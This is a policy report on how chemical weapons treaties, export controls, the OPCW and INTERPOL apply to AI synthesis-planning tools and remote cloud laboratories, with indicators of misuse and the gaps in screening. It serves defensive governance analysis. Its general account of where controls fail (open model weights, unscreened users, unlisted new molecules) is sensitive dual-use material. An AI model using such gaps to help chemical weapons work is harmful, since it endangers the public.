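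Chemistry World reports that listing the Novichok agents gave the OPCW the right to monitor states' holdings, which it does for Schedule 1 chemicals down to milligram quantities. This is a useful check on governments and companies that file declarations, but a criminal group will not file one. For criminal plots, a Schedule mainly helps by giving suppliers, customs officers and laboratories a list of names to check orders against, and a newly invented molecule won't be on it.

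### AI models and the ban on assistance

An AI model is not a chemical weapon under the CWC. The definition covers only chemicals, munitions and devices designed to release them, and equipment designed specifically for use with those munitions. A program that plans syntheses is none of these, so the treaty doesn't forbid anyone to build, own or sell one.

The treaty does restrict how people use the program. Article I also forbids states to assist, encourage or induce anyone, "in any way", to do what the treaty bans, and Article VII requires states to apply the same prohibition to people and companies. "In any way" is broad enough to include advice. A chemist who uses a synthesis-planning tool to help a friend make a nerve agent is assisting, even if the chemist does none of the laboratory work.

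The company that supplied the tool is probably assisting too if its staff learn that a customer is planning an attack and keep the account open. The treaty doesn't specify what state of mind makes assistance an offence, but national criminal laws usually require knowledge or intention. A company that sells the tool to thousands of chemists without knowing that one of them is dangerous is therefore unlikely to be committing a crime under these laws, even if it is careless about who gets access. Such carelessness may be more common than knowingly helping an attacker. The OPCW working group found that some vendors of synthesis-planning tools do little or nothing to verify their users, and that people can install other tools on their own computers.

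A government that wants to regulate such tools could reasonably argue that Article VI obliges it to, since it must take the "necessary measures" to keep toxic chemicals in peaceful use. The argument would be hard to use against an unwilling government, because the article is about chemicals and leaves each state to choose its measures.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to "natural and legal persons", meaning people and organisations. Its drafters had no reason to consider AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. If an agent ordered dangerous chemicals while pursuing a goal its user had set, prosecutors would have to find a person who intended or knew about the result.

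### Resolution 1540: every state, but a narrow definition

Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only states still outside the CWC. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 binds them as well. The Council adopted it in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions compulsory for every UN member.

The resolution imposes three main duties on states. They may not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that ban non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using such weapons, and these laws must also cover attempts, assistance and financing. They must also control "related materials" through secure storage, physical protection, border checks and export controls. A non-state actor is any person or organization acting without a state's lawful authority,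 including lone individuals, companies and terrorist groups.

The duty to pass criminal laws covers new molecules because it applies to chemical weapons in general. It also covers a person who uses an AI model to help someone else make a chemical weapon. The CWC covers both cases too, so the resolution's main contribution is to extend the obligation to the four states outside the treaty.

Whether governments must control the AI model itself depends on the definition of "related materials". These are materials, equipment and technology that could help design, develop, produce or use the weapons, provided that a relevant treaty or multilateral arrangement covers them or a state has put them on its national control list. The words "technology" and "design" seem to fit a program that designs toxic molecules, and nothing in the definition excludes software. But most AI tools are probably outside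 the definition at present, because no treaty lists general-purpose AI models or synthesis-planning tools, and the Australia Group, the obvious multilateral arrangement for chemistry, lists only a few narrow kinds of software.

The definition can grow without a new resolution. If the Australia Group added a type of chemical-design software to its lists, there would be a good case that all UN members had to control it, including those outside the Group. A state that put such software on its own list would bring it within the definition, at least for itself. This makes Resolution 1540 more adaptable than the Schedules, though some governments would resent a duty they had no part in drafting.

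Enforcement of Resolution 1540 is weak. The 1540 Committee consists of the Security Council's 15 members, assisted by a small group of experts. States had to send a first report within six months of the resolution's adoption, and nearly all have now sent at least one. The Committee records each state's laws and controls in a standard table, which shows where there are gaps but lists a law whether or not anyone enforces it. The Committee cannot inspect a laboratory or punish a state that does nothing.

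The Council has extended the Committee's mandate to November 2032, with a comprehensive review due by the end of 2027. That review would be a good occasion to ask states how their laws treat AI tools and remote laboratories. Adding these questions would not require changing the resolution.

### The Australia Group's lists and licences

The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made with imported chemicals and equipment. Its lists are the closest thing to an international standard for chemical exports. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, by Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is the fullest analysis of how these lists apply to automated science. It reports 43 participants in the group, including the European Union and all its member states. Participants agree on lists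 and guidelines, and each government then writes them into its own law. Many other states have copied the EU's version of the lists.

The chemical export-control lists cover weapon precursors, chemical plant equipment, and related technology and software. A company must apply for a licence to export anything on a list, and officials consider the buyer, the stated use and the risk of diversion. A new toxic molecule will probably not be on any list, but one of its ingredients may be, in which case officials can still question an export of that ingredient.

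The Group can also act faster than the OPCW because its members are like-minded governments that meet in private. It added precursors of the Novichok agents in February 2020, within three months of the vote in The Hague and before the new Schedule entries took effect, though it was still reacting to known agents.

Participants use catch-all controls for unlisted items. An exporter needs a licence for any item if it knows, or the authorities have told it, that the item may be for a chemical weapons programme. This is the export-control equivalent of the general purpose criterion, and in principle it covers every molecule, ingredient and program. Brockmann and colleagues note that the controls depend on intelligence or on what the exporter has found out, and that start-ups with few compliance staff are less likely to spot a customer who is hiding the real purpose.

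Participants also tell one another when they refuse a licence. Under the Group's guidelines, a government that receives an application for essentially the same export must consult the state that refused before approving it. This stops a buyer from trying the next country. The system covers only refusals by governments, so if an AI company closes an account or a remote laboratory turns away a customer, other participants won't hear about it unless someone tells them another way.

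The Group's other weakness is its membership, which doesn't include China or Russia. Some developing countries have long objected that its controls discriminate against them, citing Article XI of the CWC, which bars member states from restricting peaceful trade and scientific exchange in chemistry in ways that conflict with the treaty. The Group's supporters reply that licences block few sales and help states meet their duty not to assist weapons programmes. The dispute matters for AI because controls on software and knowledge are easier than controls on a few dozen precursors to portray as an attempt to hold back other countries' science.

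### Knowledge, software and models that anyone can download

Export controls also apply to technology transferred without a physical shipment. The Australia Group defines technology as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product, so an engineer who emails the plans of a listed reactor to a foreign customer is exporting technology. It can be technical data, such as diagrams and instructions, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. Brockmann and colleagues call controls on such transfers notoriously difficult to implement, partly because governments interpret the key terms differently.

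An AI model does not fit the definition neatly. A general-purpose chatbot contains a great deal of information about chemistry, but nobody built it to provide information on one controlled product. A particular answer, such as detailed instructions for running a listed piece of equipment, might count as technology even though the model does not. The company would then be responsible for recognizing that the answer was an export, even if no employee had read the conversation.

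The software lists cover little more. Brockmann and colleagues identify dedicated software for toxic-gas monitors on the chemical equipment list, and software for machines that make DNA on the biological one. They add that some states might control programs that use machine learning to design molecules with chosen properties. A company could therefore need a licence in one country but not in another.

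There are two important exemptions, for basic scientific research and for information or software in the public domain. The Group considers something to be in the public domain if there are no restrictions on sharing it other than copyright. The public-domain exemption makes sense for a chemistry textbook, since requiring a licence to export a book that is widely held in university libraries would achieve nothing.

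The public-domain exemption has a larger effect on AI. It appears to cover a model whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) for anyone to download and share, but not a model offered only through a company's website. Export law therefore places the fewest restrictions on the form of release in which the developer can no longer see who is using the model, close an account or correct a safety failure. Some developers attach conditions to their downloads, and a lawyer might argue that a ban on redistribution takes a model out of the public domain. That would matter only if the model also matched an item on a control list.

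Before an open model is published, a government can still decide whether to require a licence. Supporters of open models point out that once thousands of people have a copy, a licence requirement mostly burdens honest researchers. The Dutch government set a precedent in biology in 2012, when it required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing research on making a bird flu virus spread between mammals. A Dutch court agreed with the government in 2013, reasoning in part that unpublished work is not yet in the public domain. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether a licence was required.

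The same reasoning could apply to the first release of a dangerous model, if governments could agree on which models to list. The United States tried a version of this on its own in January 2025, when it issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, except those whose weights were already public. In May, before the main requirements took effect, it announced that it would withdraw the rule. The rule sorted models largely by the computing power used to train them, which is a poor guide to chemical danger because Urbina's molecule generator was small and specialised.

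### What a remote laboratory has to check

Remote laboratories are easier to regulate than AI models because each has an address, staff and a stock of chemicals. *Documenting Cloud Labs*, published by RAND in April 2025, records the size, location, number of instruments and scientific field of 15 organisations around the world. It also discusses how they could help people develop chemical or biological weapons.

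The number available to outside customers is probably much smaller. A 2026 forum post by a biosecurity researcher, *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, argues that most of RAND's 15 are internal platforms for private organisations. It names three main commercial providers, all American: Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year, and new customers have to work with the provider's staff to adapt their experiments to its machines and software. The post is about biology, but chemists would face the same obstacles. These may not last, since Ginkgo's service, which opened in March 2026, has prices from $39 a run.

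Brockmann and colleagues go through the use of a remote laboratory step by step to see where export controls would apply. Suppose the customer and the laboratory are in different countries:

1. **Preparing the experiment.** The customer opens an account, gives an affiliation and payment details, and plans the work in the provider's software. Sending a sample of a listed chemical to the laboratory requires a licence. The instructions themselves could count as controlled technology, but the SIPRI researchers think this unlikely.
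2. **Running it.** Robots carry out the work while the customer watches the data arrive and perhaps changes the instructions. Information now flows both ways across the border, and either flow could in principle need a licence.
3. **Returning the results.** The laboratory sends a report and sometimes a physical product. A licence is necessary if the product is on a list or a catch-all control applies. Most of the data would be early-stage research, which may fall under the exemption for basic science.

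Customers normally use the provider's software through a website, without receiving a copy, and governments disagree about whether such access counts as an export. An automated service also does not clearly meet the definition of technical assistance, although a laboratory's employees might be providing such assistance if they help a foreign customer design an experiment.

Export controls therefore work best where a parcel changes hands. They generally don't apply when the customer and the laboratory are in the same country, so those cases depend on domestic law. The CWC and Resolution 1540 require states to have such laws but don't specify the rules for laboratories. An operator who knowingly makes a chemical weapon for a customer commits the same crime as any other chemist who makes one. The CWC's routine inspections are unlikely to cover a research laboratory, because it produces far less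 than the tonnages that trigger them.

Some jurisdictions have laws that fit remote laboratories better than export licensing does. A Hong Kong Legislative Council brief describes an ordinance that prohibits services intended to assist the development or production of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Such a law covers an experiment sold over the internet even if no goods move, and however a court defines an export. But prosecutors must still prove intent, so the law is better suited to punishing accomplices than to making laboratories check their customers.

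Customer screening is largely voluntary. Brockmann and colleagues report that press coverage of the risks led at least some providers to start screening the experiments that customers request. US laboratories have reported that working with the authorities helped them improve their customer checks. The forum post describes a process in which the provider asks about the protocol and its purpose, which makes starting work more like becoming a client than placing an order. These questions are a safeguard, but providers ask them partly because the technology is still awkward to use. As ordering becomes easier and cheaper, providers will have a commercial reason to stop asking unless a rule or an industry standard requires it.

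Identity checks also work better against lone individuals, who may struggle to show a credible affiliation, than against governments, which can send requests through a genuine university or research institute. The SIPRI researchers think a state with a small team and poor facilities could gain a great deal from a remote laboratory. But they stress that the help would be limited for any attacker. Making a large quantity would probably attract attention, so misuse would most likely involve developing and testing an agent, and the attacker would still have to work out large-scale production and delivery elsewhere.

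Companies that make synthetic DNA offer a partial model for screening. In 2009 several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members share a protocol for checking orders and customers. Its members now account for up to 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity for gene-length DNA and include a major remote laboratory. Just as a DNA company can compare an order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens, a chemistry laboratory can compare a requested molecule with the Schedules and the Australia Group's lists. This will catch known agents and listed precursors, but Brockmann and colleagues see few warning signs that a company could use for new molecules. Software that predicts toxicity might help, but it would also flag many experimental medicines, so a person with chemical training would have to review the results.

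Governments have known about these problems for some time. *Laboratories in the cloud* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) describes a closed Australia Group meeting in Paris where delegates received plastic pipettes to help them think about how to treat robotic ones. Six years later, the SIPRI researchers were still recommending that the Group start discussing how licences apply to the services these laboratories sell online. They also noted that the Group, unlike the EU and two other export-control groups, had published no guidance for companies on setting up internal compliance programmes.

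The machines in a remote laboratory record every instruction and result, so the police could reconstruct an experiment in more detail than they could from a chemist's notebook. Proving that someone broke export law is harder, because many countries require evidence of intent, and in an automated laboratory there may be no employee who understood what the customer was doing. The SIPRI researchers suggest that licensing officials visit remote laboratories early and explain their obligations. After such a visit, a laboratory can't claim that it didn't know it was supposed to check.

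## What is the OPCW doing about AI, and does it have the means?

The OPCW began working seriously on AI in 2024, and in March 2026 it published 16 recommendations from a group of expert advisers. Some of them would cost little and could help other bodies notice a plot. But the OPCW can't order an AI company to do anything. In November 2026 it also lacked about a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues in full.

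### From an expert meeting to a working group

In 2012, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Director-General, noted the growth of chemical databases, and it included a section on big data and AI in its 2018 report. The OPCW's work on AI sped up in April 2024, when Fernando Arias, then Director-General, invited ten outside experts to The Hague for two days. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the participants.

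That October, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat on AI and the CWC. According to the Moroccan news agency MAP, the host government wanted to improve collective understanding of the challenges and find ways to use AI to strengthen the treaty. The conference drew 190 people from 46 member states, a respectable turnout for a technical subject but less than a quarter of the membership.

In July 2024, Arias announced that he would set up a Temporary Working Group on AI, as the Board had recommended (OPCW, 2025). The group's mandate covered the calendar year 2025. Its 15 members, from 14 countries, were drawn from universities, technology firms, the chemical industry and the Board itself. They met in The Hague in April and September and in Shanghai in June, and heard 26 presentations. The European Union and the United States paid for the group's activities, and China hosted the Shanghai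 meeting.

CBW Events' catalogue *OPCW institutional documents* dates the group's report to 3 March 2026. A week later, in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Arias said the report still needed formal adoption by the Board and then his endorsement. He had released it early so that governments could start discussing it. The Board's next session was due on 5–8 May, according to OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). By October, Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior had succeeded Arias, so she now decides how much of the advice her staff carry out. Endorsement would not bind any member state, since the Board only gives advice.

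### What the OPCW can do without a mandate

The OPCW's working group acknowledges that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The CWC gives it powers over chemicals, declared plants and allegations of use, and only the member states could add AI models or software companies to that list. The Secretariat is cautious about interpreting its powers broadly, even where chemicals are plainly involved. After allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, Arias told the Council that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

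Still, the group thinks the OPCW is well placed to help close gaps in how others govern AI. Its main example is helping to develop certification standards for preventing chemical misuse. The group doesn't work out the details, but the OPCW could offer expertise that software companies lack. A company that sells synthesis-planning software may employ nobody who has handled a nerve agent. OPCW chemists could help write a confidential set of test requests that a safe product should refuse. An independent laboratory could then run the tests and certify the products that pass.

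Such a certificate would matter only if somebody asked for it. Universities and drug companies might do so when they buy software, and a government could make it a condition of sale. The makers of a free program that anyone can install have less reason to apply, and a user could remove the safeguards afterwards. A certificate could also go out of date, because the version on sale in June may differ from the one tested in January.

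### The recommendations on cooperation

Eight of the 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own software, staff and training. The other eight are about watching the field, working with outsiders and helping member states.

The group wants regular assessments of AI, whether by OPCW staff, expert meetings or small panels of the Board, because a single study can quickly become outdated. Its members met to draft their own report in December 2025, before Anthropic had released any of the Claude Mythos models, whose chemistry ratings are among the most detailed evidence now available. The group also asks the OPCW to monitor automated laboratories formally and to run exercises based on real uses. For example, staff might pose as an ordinary customer, order a harmless experiment and see which questions the provider asks.

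The Secretariat would keep an up-to-date list of companies and projects that offer AI tools for planning chemical syntheses, with special attention to tools the public can use without an identity check. The list would record how people get access and what safeguards exist. OPCW staff could then contact the vendors of most concern, explain the treaty, and encourage them to check who users are and why they want access, block requests for prohibited chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before release.

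Of all the recommendations, this one probably offers the most benefit for the resources it needs, because it requires a few people and no new powers. Many small software firms may never have heard of the CWC. But the OPCW would have to keep parts of the list confidential, since a public directory of tools that don't screen their users would help people seeking chemical weapons.

**Partnerships with developers and publishers.** The group suggests working with AI developers, chemists, professional societies and scientific journals. The Hague Ethical Guidelines, a set of principles for the responsible practice of chemistry that the OPCW promotes, offer a precedent. Journals have more direct influence than a code of ethics, because an editor can ask the developers of a new molecule-design model to withhold some data or to release the model only to identified researchers. In 2025 the US National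 Academies brought editors and scientific societies together to discuss this problem for computer models of biological agents, and chemistry journals could draw on the result. Journals can delay and discourage the release of such work but not prevent it, because an author could still post it on a public website.

The Secretariat would "twin" countries that have advanced AI skills with countries that have fewer. This follows an OPCW scheme, started in 2002, in which experienced chemical laboratories train less experienced ones through visits, mentoring and help with equipment. The group would add a shared store of anonymised data and a training programme for member states. It prioritises managing data well and recognising misuse, because many states could not afford the rest.

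In the laboratory scheme, both partners have a clear goal and can tell when they have met it, because a laboratory must pass proficiency tests before the OPCW will trust its analyses. The AI version would lack this advantage, since no comparable test exists for a National Authority's competence in AI. Without one, twinning could easily become a series of visits that achieve little. A modest target might help, such as being able to respond sensibly to a mock warning from an AI company within a day.

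### Four signs of misuse and who could see them

The group also recommends that the OPCW develop a list of misuse indicators, which are observable signs that national authorities would use to recognise when someone may be using AI to make a chemical weapon. Misuse here includes accidents by people who don't understand what they are making. The group proposes four indicators and suggests workshops with experts from member states to refine them. It doesn't say who would watch for each one, so the table adds this.

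| Proposed indicator | Who could observe it | A common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or making scheduled or toxic chemicals, or new relatives of them, with no legitimate reason | Suppliers and remote laboratories; customs services, if the goods cross a border | A genuine researcher whose order doesn't state the purpose |
| Unusual patterns of queries on a synthesis platform | The company that runs the platform; nobody, if the software runs on the user's own computer | A student, a safety tester or a toxicologist |
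| Sensitive queries through a connection that hides the user's identity | The platform company, and perhaps the firm that resells access to it | A business hiding a new product from competitors |
| Rapid trials of new precursors or intermediate chemicals | Remote laboratories and contract manufacturers; a software company, if the trials are only on a computer | Ordinary drug discovery |

The OPCW itself would seldom see any of these. Its inspectors might come across the first at a declared plant, but the OPCW has no access to a company's query logs and receives no copies of orders. Its natural role is to use its knowledge of chemical weapons to write the list and keep it current, while companies and police forces would have to look for the items on it.

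Each sign is also weak on its own. Suppose a software company has 100,000 users, one of whom is planning an attack, and a query pattern fits the attacker and 1 per cent of everybody else. The company would have about 1,000 suspicious accounts, all but one of them harmless, and no obvious way to tell which was the attacker's. If the attacker had also tried to buy an unusual chemical under a false company name, identifying them would be much easier. But the software company would know only about the queries and the supplier only about the order, and neither would have a reason to contact the other.

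The indicators will be most useful if someone can combine them, but the OPCW group does not propose a body to do that. A National Authority is the obvious candidate in principle, but one that consists of one or two officials in a ministry would need help from the police.

Sharing the list also poses a secrecy problem, because companies need to know which signs to look for, but an attacker who has read the list can try to avoid them. The four published candidate signs are too general to help an attacker much. A working version would have to be more specific, so the OPCW would probably need to share it only with governments and vetted firms.

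### How AI would help with declarations

The most developed proposal for the OPCW's own use of AI concerns the declarations that roughly 90 states submit. Nearly a third of those states use non-standard formats, such as printed pages and handwriting, which OPCW staff have to type into the system. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages and can be in any of six languages. The archive goes back to 1997 and much of it is still on paper, so staff cannot easily search it for trends or contradictions.

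The group based its design on work at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which faces a similar pile of documents about nuclear material. It would go roughly as follows:

1. **Reading and translating.** Software turns each document into text and translates it into English. A person who is fluent in both languages checks the translation, which is harder than it sounds because one compound can have several names.
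2. **Extracting the facts.** The software picks out details such as the chemical, the quantity and the site, and puts them in a standard form. An expert compares the form with the original, corrects the software's mistakes and approves the record.
3. **Storing the record.** The approved data go into a secure database that logs who changed, approved or opened each entry. Staff can search it by meaning, so a query about nerve agents would also find a document that uses a more technical name.
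4. **Looking for problems.** Software flags inconsistencies, and staff decide whether to ask the state about them.

A declaration is a government's formal statement under a treaty, so the system must keep the state's original words and figures, including any errors. A program that corrected a misplaced decimal point might erase a discrepancy that an inspector needed to see.

The group's best example of a benefit is finding mismatches between two countries' reports. If one state declares exporting 50 tonnes of a scheduled chemical and the buyer's government declares importing 5, somebody has made a typing error, counted differently or lost track of 45 tonnes. Software could find every such pair in the archive, but only people could determine which explanation was true.

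A human reviewer who has approved several hundred correct records in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully. The group recommends training staff to distrust confident output, setting an error rate above which the OPCW would review the system, and starting with a small pilot. It also insists that the system run on computers with no connection to outside networks, as the IAEA's does, because declarations contain commercial and military secrets. The OPCW would therefore need a model it could install on its own machines, which rules out many leading commercial models, but reading forms probably doesn't require the best model available.

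All this would make the OPCW better at its existing job, which is mostly to check what governments report about themselves. It could help expose a state that was secretly diverting chemicals or a company that had lost some, but it would not help find a lone individual, who files no declaration.

The group also suggests that the OPCW use AI tools to map the chemicals that resemble known agents, along with their likely toxicity and how easily instruments could detect them. This addresses the problem of new molecules more directly, because it would give the OPCW some warning of what the Schedules miss before an attack forced it to respond, as happened with the Novichok agents. The results would amount to a ranked list of candidate weapons, so they would need at least as much protection as the declarations.

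### The AI Research Challenge

In July 2024 the OPCW invited research teams to propose ways that AI could help its work. It chose four projects, which ran through 2025:

- The University of Alberta in Canada took on *Developing AI-powered chemical language models to predict novel toxic compounds* (2025). The aim is a reference library that would help the OPCW identify both known and unknown agents.
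- The Dutch research organisation TNO worked on *Developing AI-based models for automatic identification of scheduled chemicals* (2025), which should also help to trace where a substance came from.
- Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran *Using existing open-source data, developing AI tools* (2025). Its tools look for the signature of a chemical in mass spectrometry data, which record the weights of a molecule and its fragments.
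- The Korea Military Academy chose *Building a big data repository of organophosphorus compound toxicities and vapour pressures* (2025). Organophosphorus compounds are the family that includes nerve agents, and vapour pressure indicates how readily a liquid evaporates into air that people breathe. Inspectors could use the data to plan missions and choose protective equipment.

These projects address the difficulty of identifying new chemicals. Laboratories usually identify a chemical by comparing its signature with a library of known ones, which has no entry for a molecule that nobody has made before. A model that can predict the signature, or at least recognise the chemical family, gives an analyst a starting point. The laboratory would still have to confirm the answer with a real reference sample before a government could use it to accuse anyone.

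Predictions of toxicity deserve more caution. The working group cites a study in which software achieved 87 per cent balanced accuracy across nine toxicity tests, while repeated animal tests agreed with each other only 81 per cent of the time. But the software's score is an average over a very large set of chemicals, so doubts remain about its accuracy on unfamiliar molecules.

The teams' final reports were due by the end of 2025. OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) describes the projects as tests of technical feasibility, so even a good result would be an early step towards a tool inspectors could carry. In March 2026 the working group thought the results might help the OPCW choose detection models, and proposed workshops with its partner laboratories to identify the most promising. All four projects are mainly about recognising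 and understanding chemicals, and none would detect a plot at the stage when someone was only asking a chatbot questions.

### Workshops and the positions of governments

The OPCW held its first AI training event for member states in Shanghai in June 2025, with China as co-organiser. Thirty-nine participants from 28 states attended four days of talks and site visits. One speaker demonstrated an online tool that maps out ways to make known and unknown compounds, which must have made the dual-use problem clear. The participants recommended that the OPCW consider using AI in its own work and called for AI guidelines consistent with the CWC. The Secretariat promised to hold the training every year and to add AI to its meetings with the chemical industry. It is also looking at whether AI could review states' draft laws for implementing the treaty.

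A year later, the OPCW took up AI again in Seoul. Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026) reports that an annual workshop there on the peaceful use of chemistry focused on AI for the first time.

Judging from the Shanghai programme, China presents AI mainly as a matter of development and fair access. The event's theme was "AI for Good and for All", and speakers offered China's AI rules as a case study. Participants worried about a widening technology gap and asked for better access to AI. This emphasis on access fits with some developing countries' objections to the Australia Group's export controls. It is also popular, since most member states have more to gain from training than from new restrictions.

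South Korea gives more equal weight to AI's benefits and risks. The Republic of Korea's *Agenda Item 21* (2025), a statement to the member states' annual conference that November, describes AI as both a help to peaceful chemistry and verification and a source of risk. It also praises the Scientific Advisory Board's work on AI and chemical forensics. South Korea has contributed a research team for the Challenge, a venue for the Seoul workshop and, in March 2026, €83,000 for OPCW activities.

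The EU and the United States have supported the AI work mainly by funding the working group. In its *Statement to the 29th Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the UK government took a similar line to South Korea's, speaking of new risks and opportunities and thanking Morocco for the Rabat conference.

Governments have little open disagreement about the OPCW's work on AI, but their agreement is limited. They can all support workshops, research and better software for the Secretariat. Requiring AI vendors to check their users, or having the OPCW help certify products, would mean regulating a valuable industry, and the countries with the largest AI companies would bear most of the cost.

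### The budget crisis

Dallafior's main news for the member states in The Hague on 23 November 2026 was financial. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported for Reuters that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. A few days earlier, Dallafior had told staff by email that the organisation's largest contributor (the United States) had not yet paid in full for 2026.

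Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, puts the unpaid dues at about €20 million. It quotes Dallafior as having told every branch of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December to assess the situation and reconsider the plans for 2027. *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026), from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, warns that operations could stop from 1 January. Both reports give the same reason, which is that an organisation that keeps signing contracts without the cash to honour them will breach its obligations.

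There were earlier signs of the shortfall. In October, Koblentz (2026) warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The same month, Stricker (2026) noted in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had itself described the two affected agencies as directly advancing American security and economic interests. The gap would mostly close if Washington paid, and a late payment is easier to fix than a withdrawal from the treaty. Until Washington pays, Dallafior has to plan for the possibility that the money may not come.

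AI is unlikely to be the OPCW's first priority for its remaining funds. The organisation may have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria, which Arias called its most complex and resource-intensive task. A Director-General would find it hard to justify a new database while chemical weapons still had to be destroyed.

The recommendations vary widely in the resources they need. A vendor list and a first set of misuse indicators would take some staff time and a few meetings, much of it online. The declarations system would take far more. The working group notes that similar systems elsewhere required substantial investment at the start to prepare data, test the software and train people to supervise it. The group also wants the OPCW to recruit data scientists and software engineers, which is hard during a pause in operations and when private companies pay them very well.

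Gifts from individual governments could fund some of the work, as they did for the working group. They suit projects with a clear end, such as a workshop or a pilot, but are a poor way to pay permanent staff. Donors also favour the work that interests them. The sums are small compared with the missing €20 million; South Korea's €83,000 is less than 0.5 per cent of it.

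## How do police and customs services share warnings about dangerous chemicals?

The OPCW's advisers want a list of signs of misuse, but they don't name anyone to put the signs together. Police and customs services already run several networks that carry warnings between countries, and the one for drug ingredients can stop a suspicious shipment before it leaves port. All of these networks need somebody to recognise a chemical, company or person as suspect, so they would help much more against a plot that uses known precursors than against one based on an unlisted molecule.

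### How a warning travels through INTERPOL

Each of INTERPOL's 196 member countries has a National Central Bureau, usually within its national police. INTERPOL (2026) describes these bureaus as the critical liaison between the organisation and national forces.

Suppose detectives raid a garage and find a man making a toxic chemical from ingredients he bought from a dealer abroad. They tell their national bureau, which uses INTERPOL's secure network, I-24/7, to ask the dealer's country who else bought the same ingredients. The bureau can alert several countries at once by sending a diffusion, which goes only to the members it chooses. It can also check the man's name, fingerprints and passport against INTERPOL's databases. One of these, Watchmaker, covers people linked to bombs and chemical weapons, according to Barlaman Today's *Interpol Counterterrorism Director Discusses Chemical Security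 in Marrakech* (2022).

INTERPOL is also introducing NEXUS, a secure messaging system that lets police in different countries coordinate a case in real time. Security On Screen's *INTERPOL Heads of NCBs convene to shape global policing future* reports that bureau heads discussed how to speed up its adoption.

If the case matters to many countries, the bureau can ask INTERPOL's headquarters in Lyon to publish a notice, a standard alert to members. The notice's colour shows what kind of alert it is. The purposes below come from INTERPOL's *About Notices*, and the examples are hypothetical.

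| Notice | Purpose | Example in a chemical case |
|---|---|---|
| Purple | Share or request information on criminals' methods, devices and ways of hiding things | How the man in the garage disguised his orders |
| Orange | Warn of a serious and imminent threat to public safety | A stolen cylinder of toxic gas that may have crossed a border |
| Green | Warn about a person whose criminal activities may endanger the public | A convicted poisoner who is travelling |
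| Red | Find a wanted person and seek their arrest | An accomplice who fled before the raid |

In 2023, someone sent USB keys with explosives hidden inside to media stations in Ecuador. INTERPOL published a Purple Notice about the method, according to its *Sharing information critical to tackling chemical threats* (2023). A police officer in another country who had read the notice would know to suspect an unexpected USB key mailed to a newsroom, even if the sender had no connection to the Ecuadorian case.

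An Orange Notice has to meet a higher standard. According to Mondaq's *What Are the Types of INTERPOL Notices*, the threat must be urgent and of significant international concern, and the requesting country needs reliable evidence. A stolen gas cylinder would probably qualify, but a chatbot account with alarming questions in its history probably wouldn't unless police had also found something like a purchase or a stated target.

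Purple Notices therefore look like the better tool for AI misuse. If police discovered that a plotter had used a false university affiliation to order work from a remote laboratory, a notice could prompt forces everywhere to ask their own laboratories about similar customers. Whoever wrote the notice would have to choose the details carefully, because police in 196 countries might read it and a full account of a successful method would also help anyone who wanted to copy it.

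### The limits of INTERPOL's powers

INTERPOL cannot arrest anyone. Even a Red Notice has only the legal force that each member gives it, although many members treat one as a valid request for provisional arrest, according to INTERPOL (2025). In 2017, INTERPOL published Red Notices for four North Koreans whom Malaysia wanted over the killing of Kim Jong-nam, but the men had reportedly already returned to North Korea, which isn't a member.

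INTERPOL also depends on the information its members send. A national force may hold information back because it fears a leak, wants to protect an informant or has nobody free to write the report. The country that supplies information can restrict which other members see it. This encourages countries to share sensitive material, but it means that two forces can each have part of the evidence in a case without knowing that the other has the rest.

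Article 3 of INTERPOL's constitution forbids any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character. INTERPOL can help police look for a person wanted by a court for poisoning someone, but it can't investigate a government's weapons programme.

Some governments try to get round the rule. Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on Paper* cites the US group Freedom House, which recorded 11 incidents in 2025 of governments using Red Notices or diffusions to repress people abroad. Accusing an exiled opponent of planning a chemical attack would be an effective way to discredit them, and a few lines from a chatbot conversation are easy to quote out of context. INTERPOL's lawyers have good reason to ask for more evidence before they publish a name, even though this causes delays in a genuine emergency.

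### The Global Congress on Chemical Security

Most of INTERPOL's international work on chemicals goes through the Global Congress on Chemical Security and Emerging Threats, a network of police, officials, companies and academics. It started in 2018 at the request of a working group in the Global Partnership, a G7-led programme against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. INTERPOL's *Chemical terrorism* (2018) reports that about 200 delegates from nearly 40 countries attended the first meeting, in Lyon. The sixth meeting, in Panama City from 21 to 24 September 2026, drew 370 participants from 110 countries, according to INTERPOL's *Global experts warn of evolving chemical security threats* (2026).

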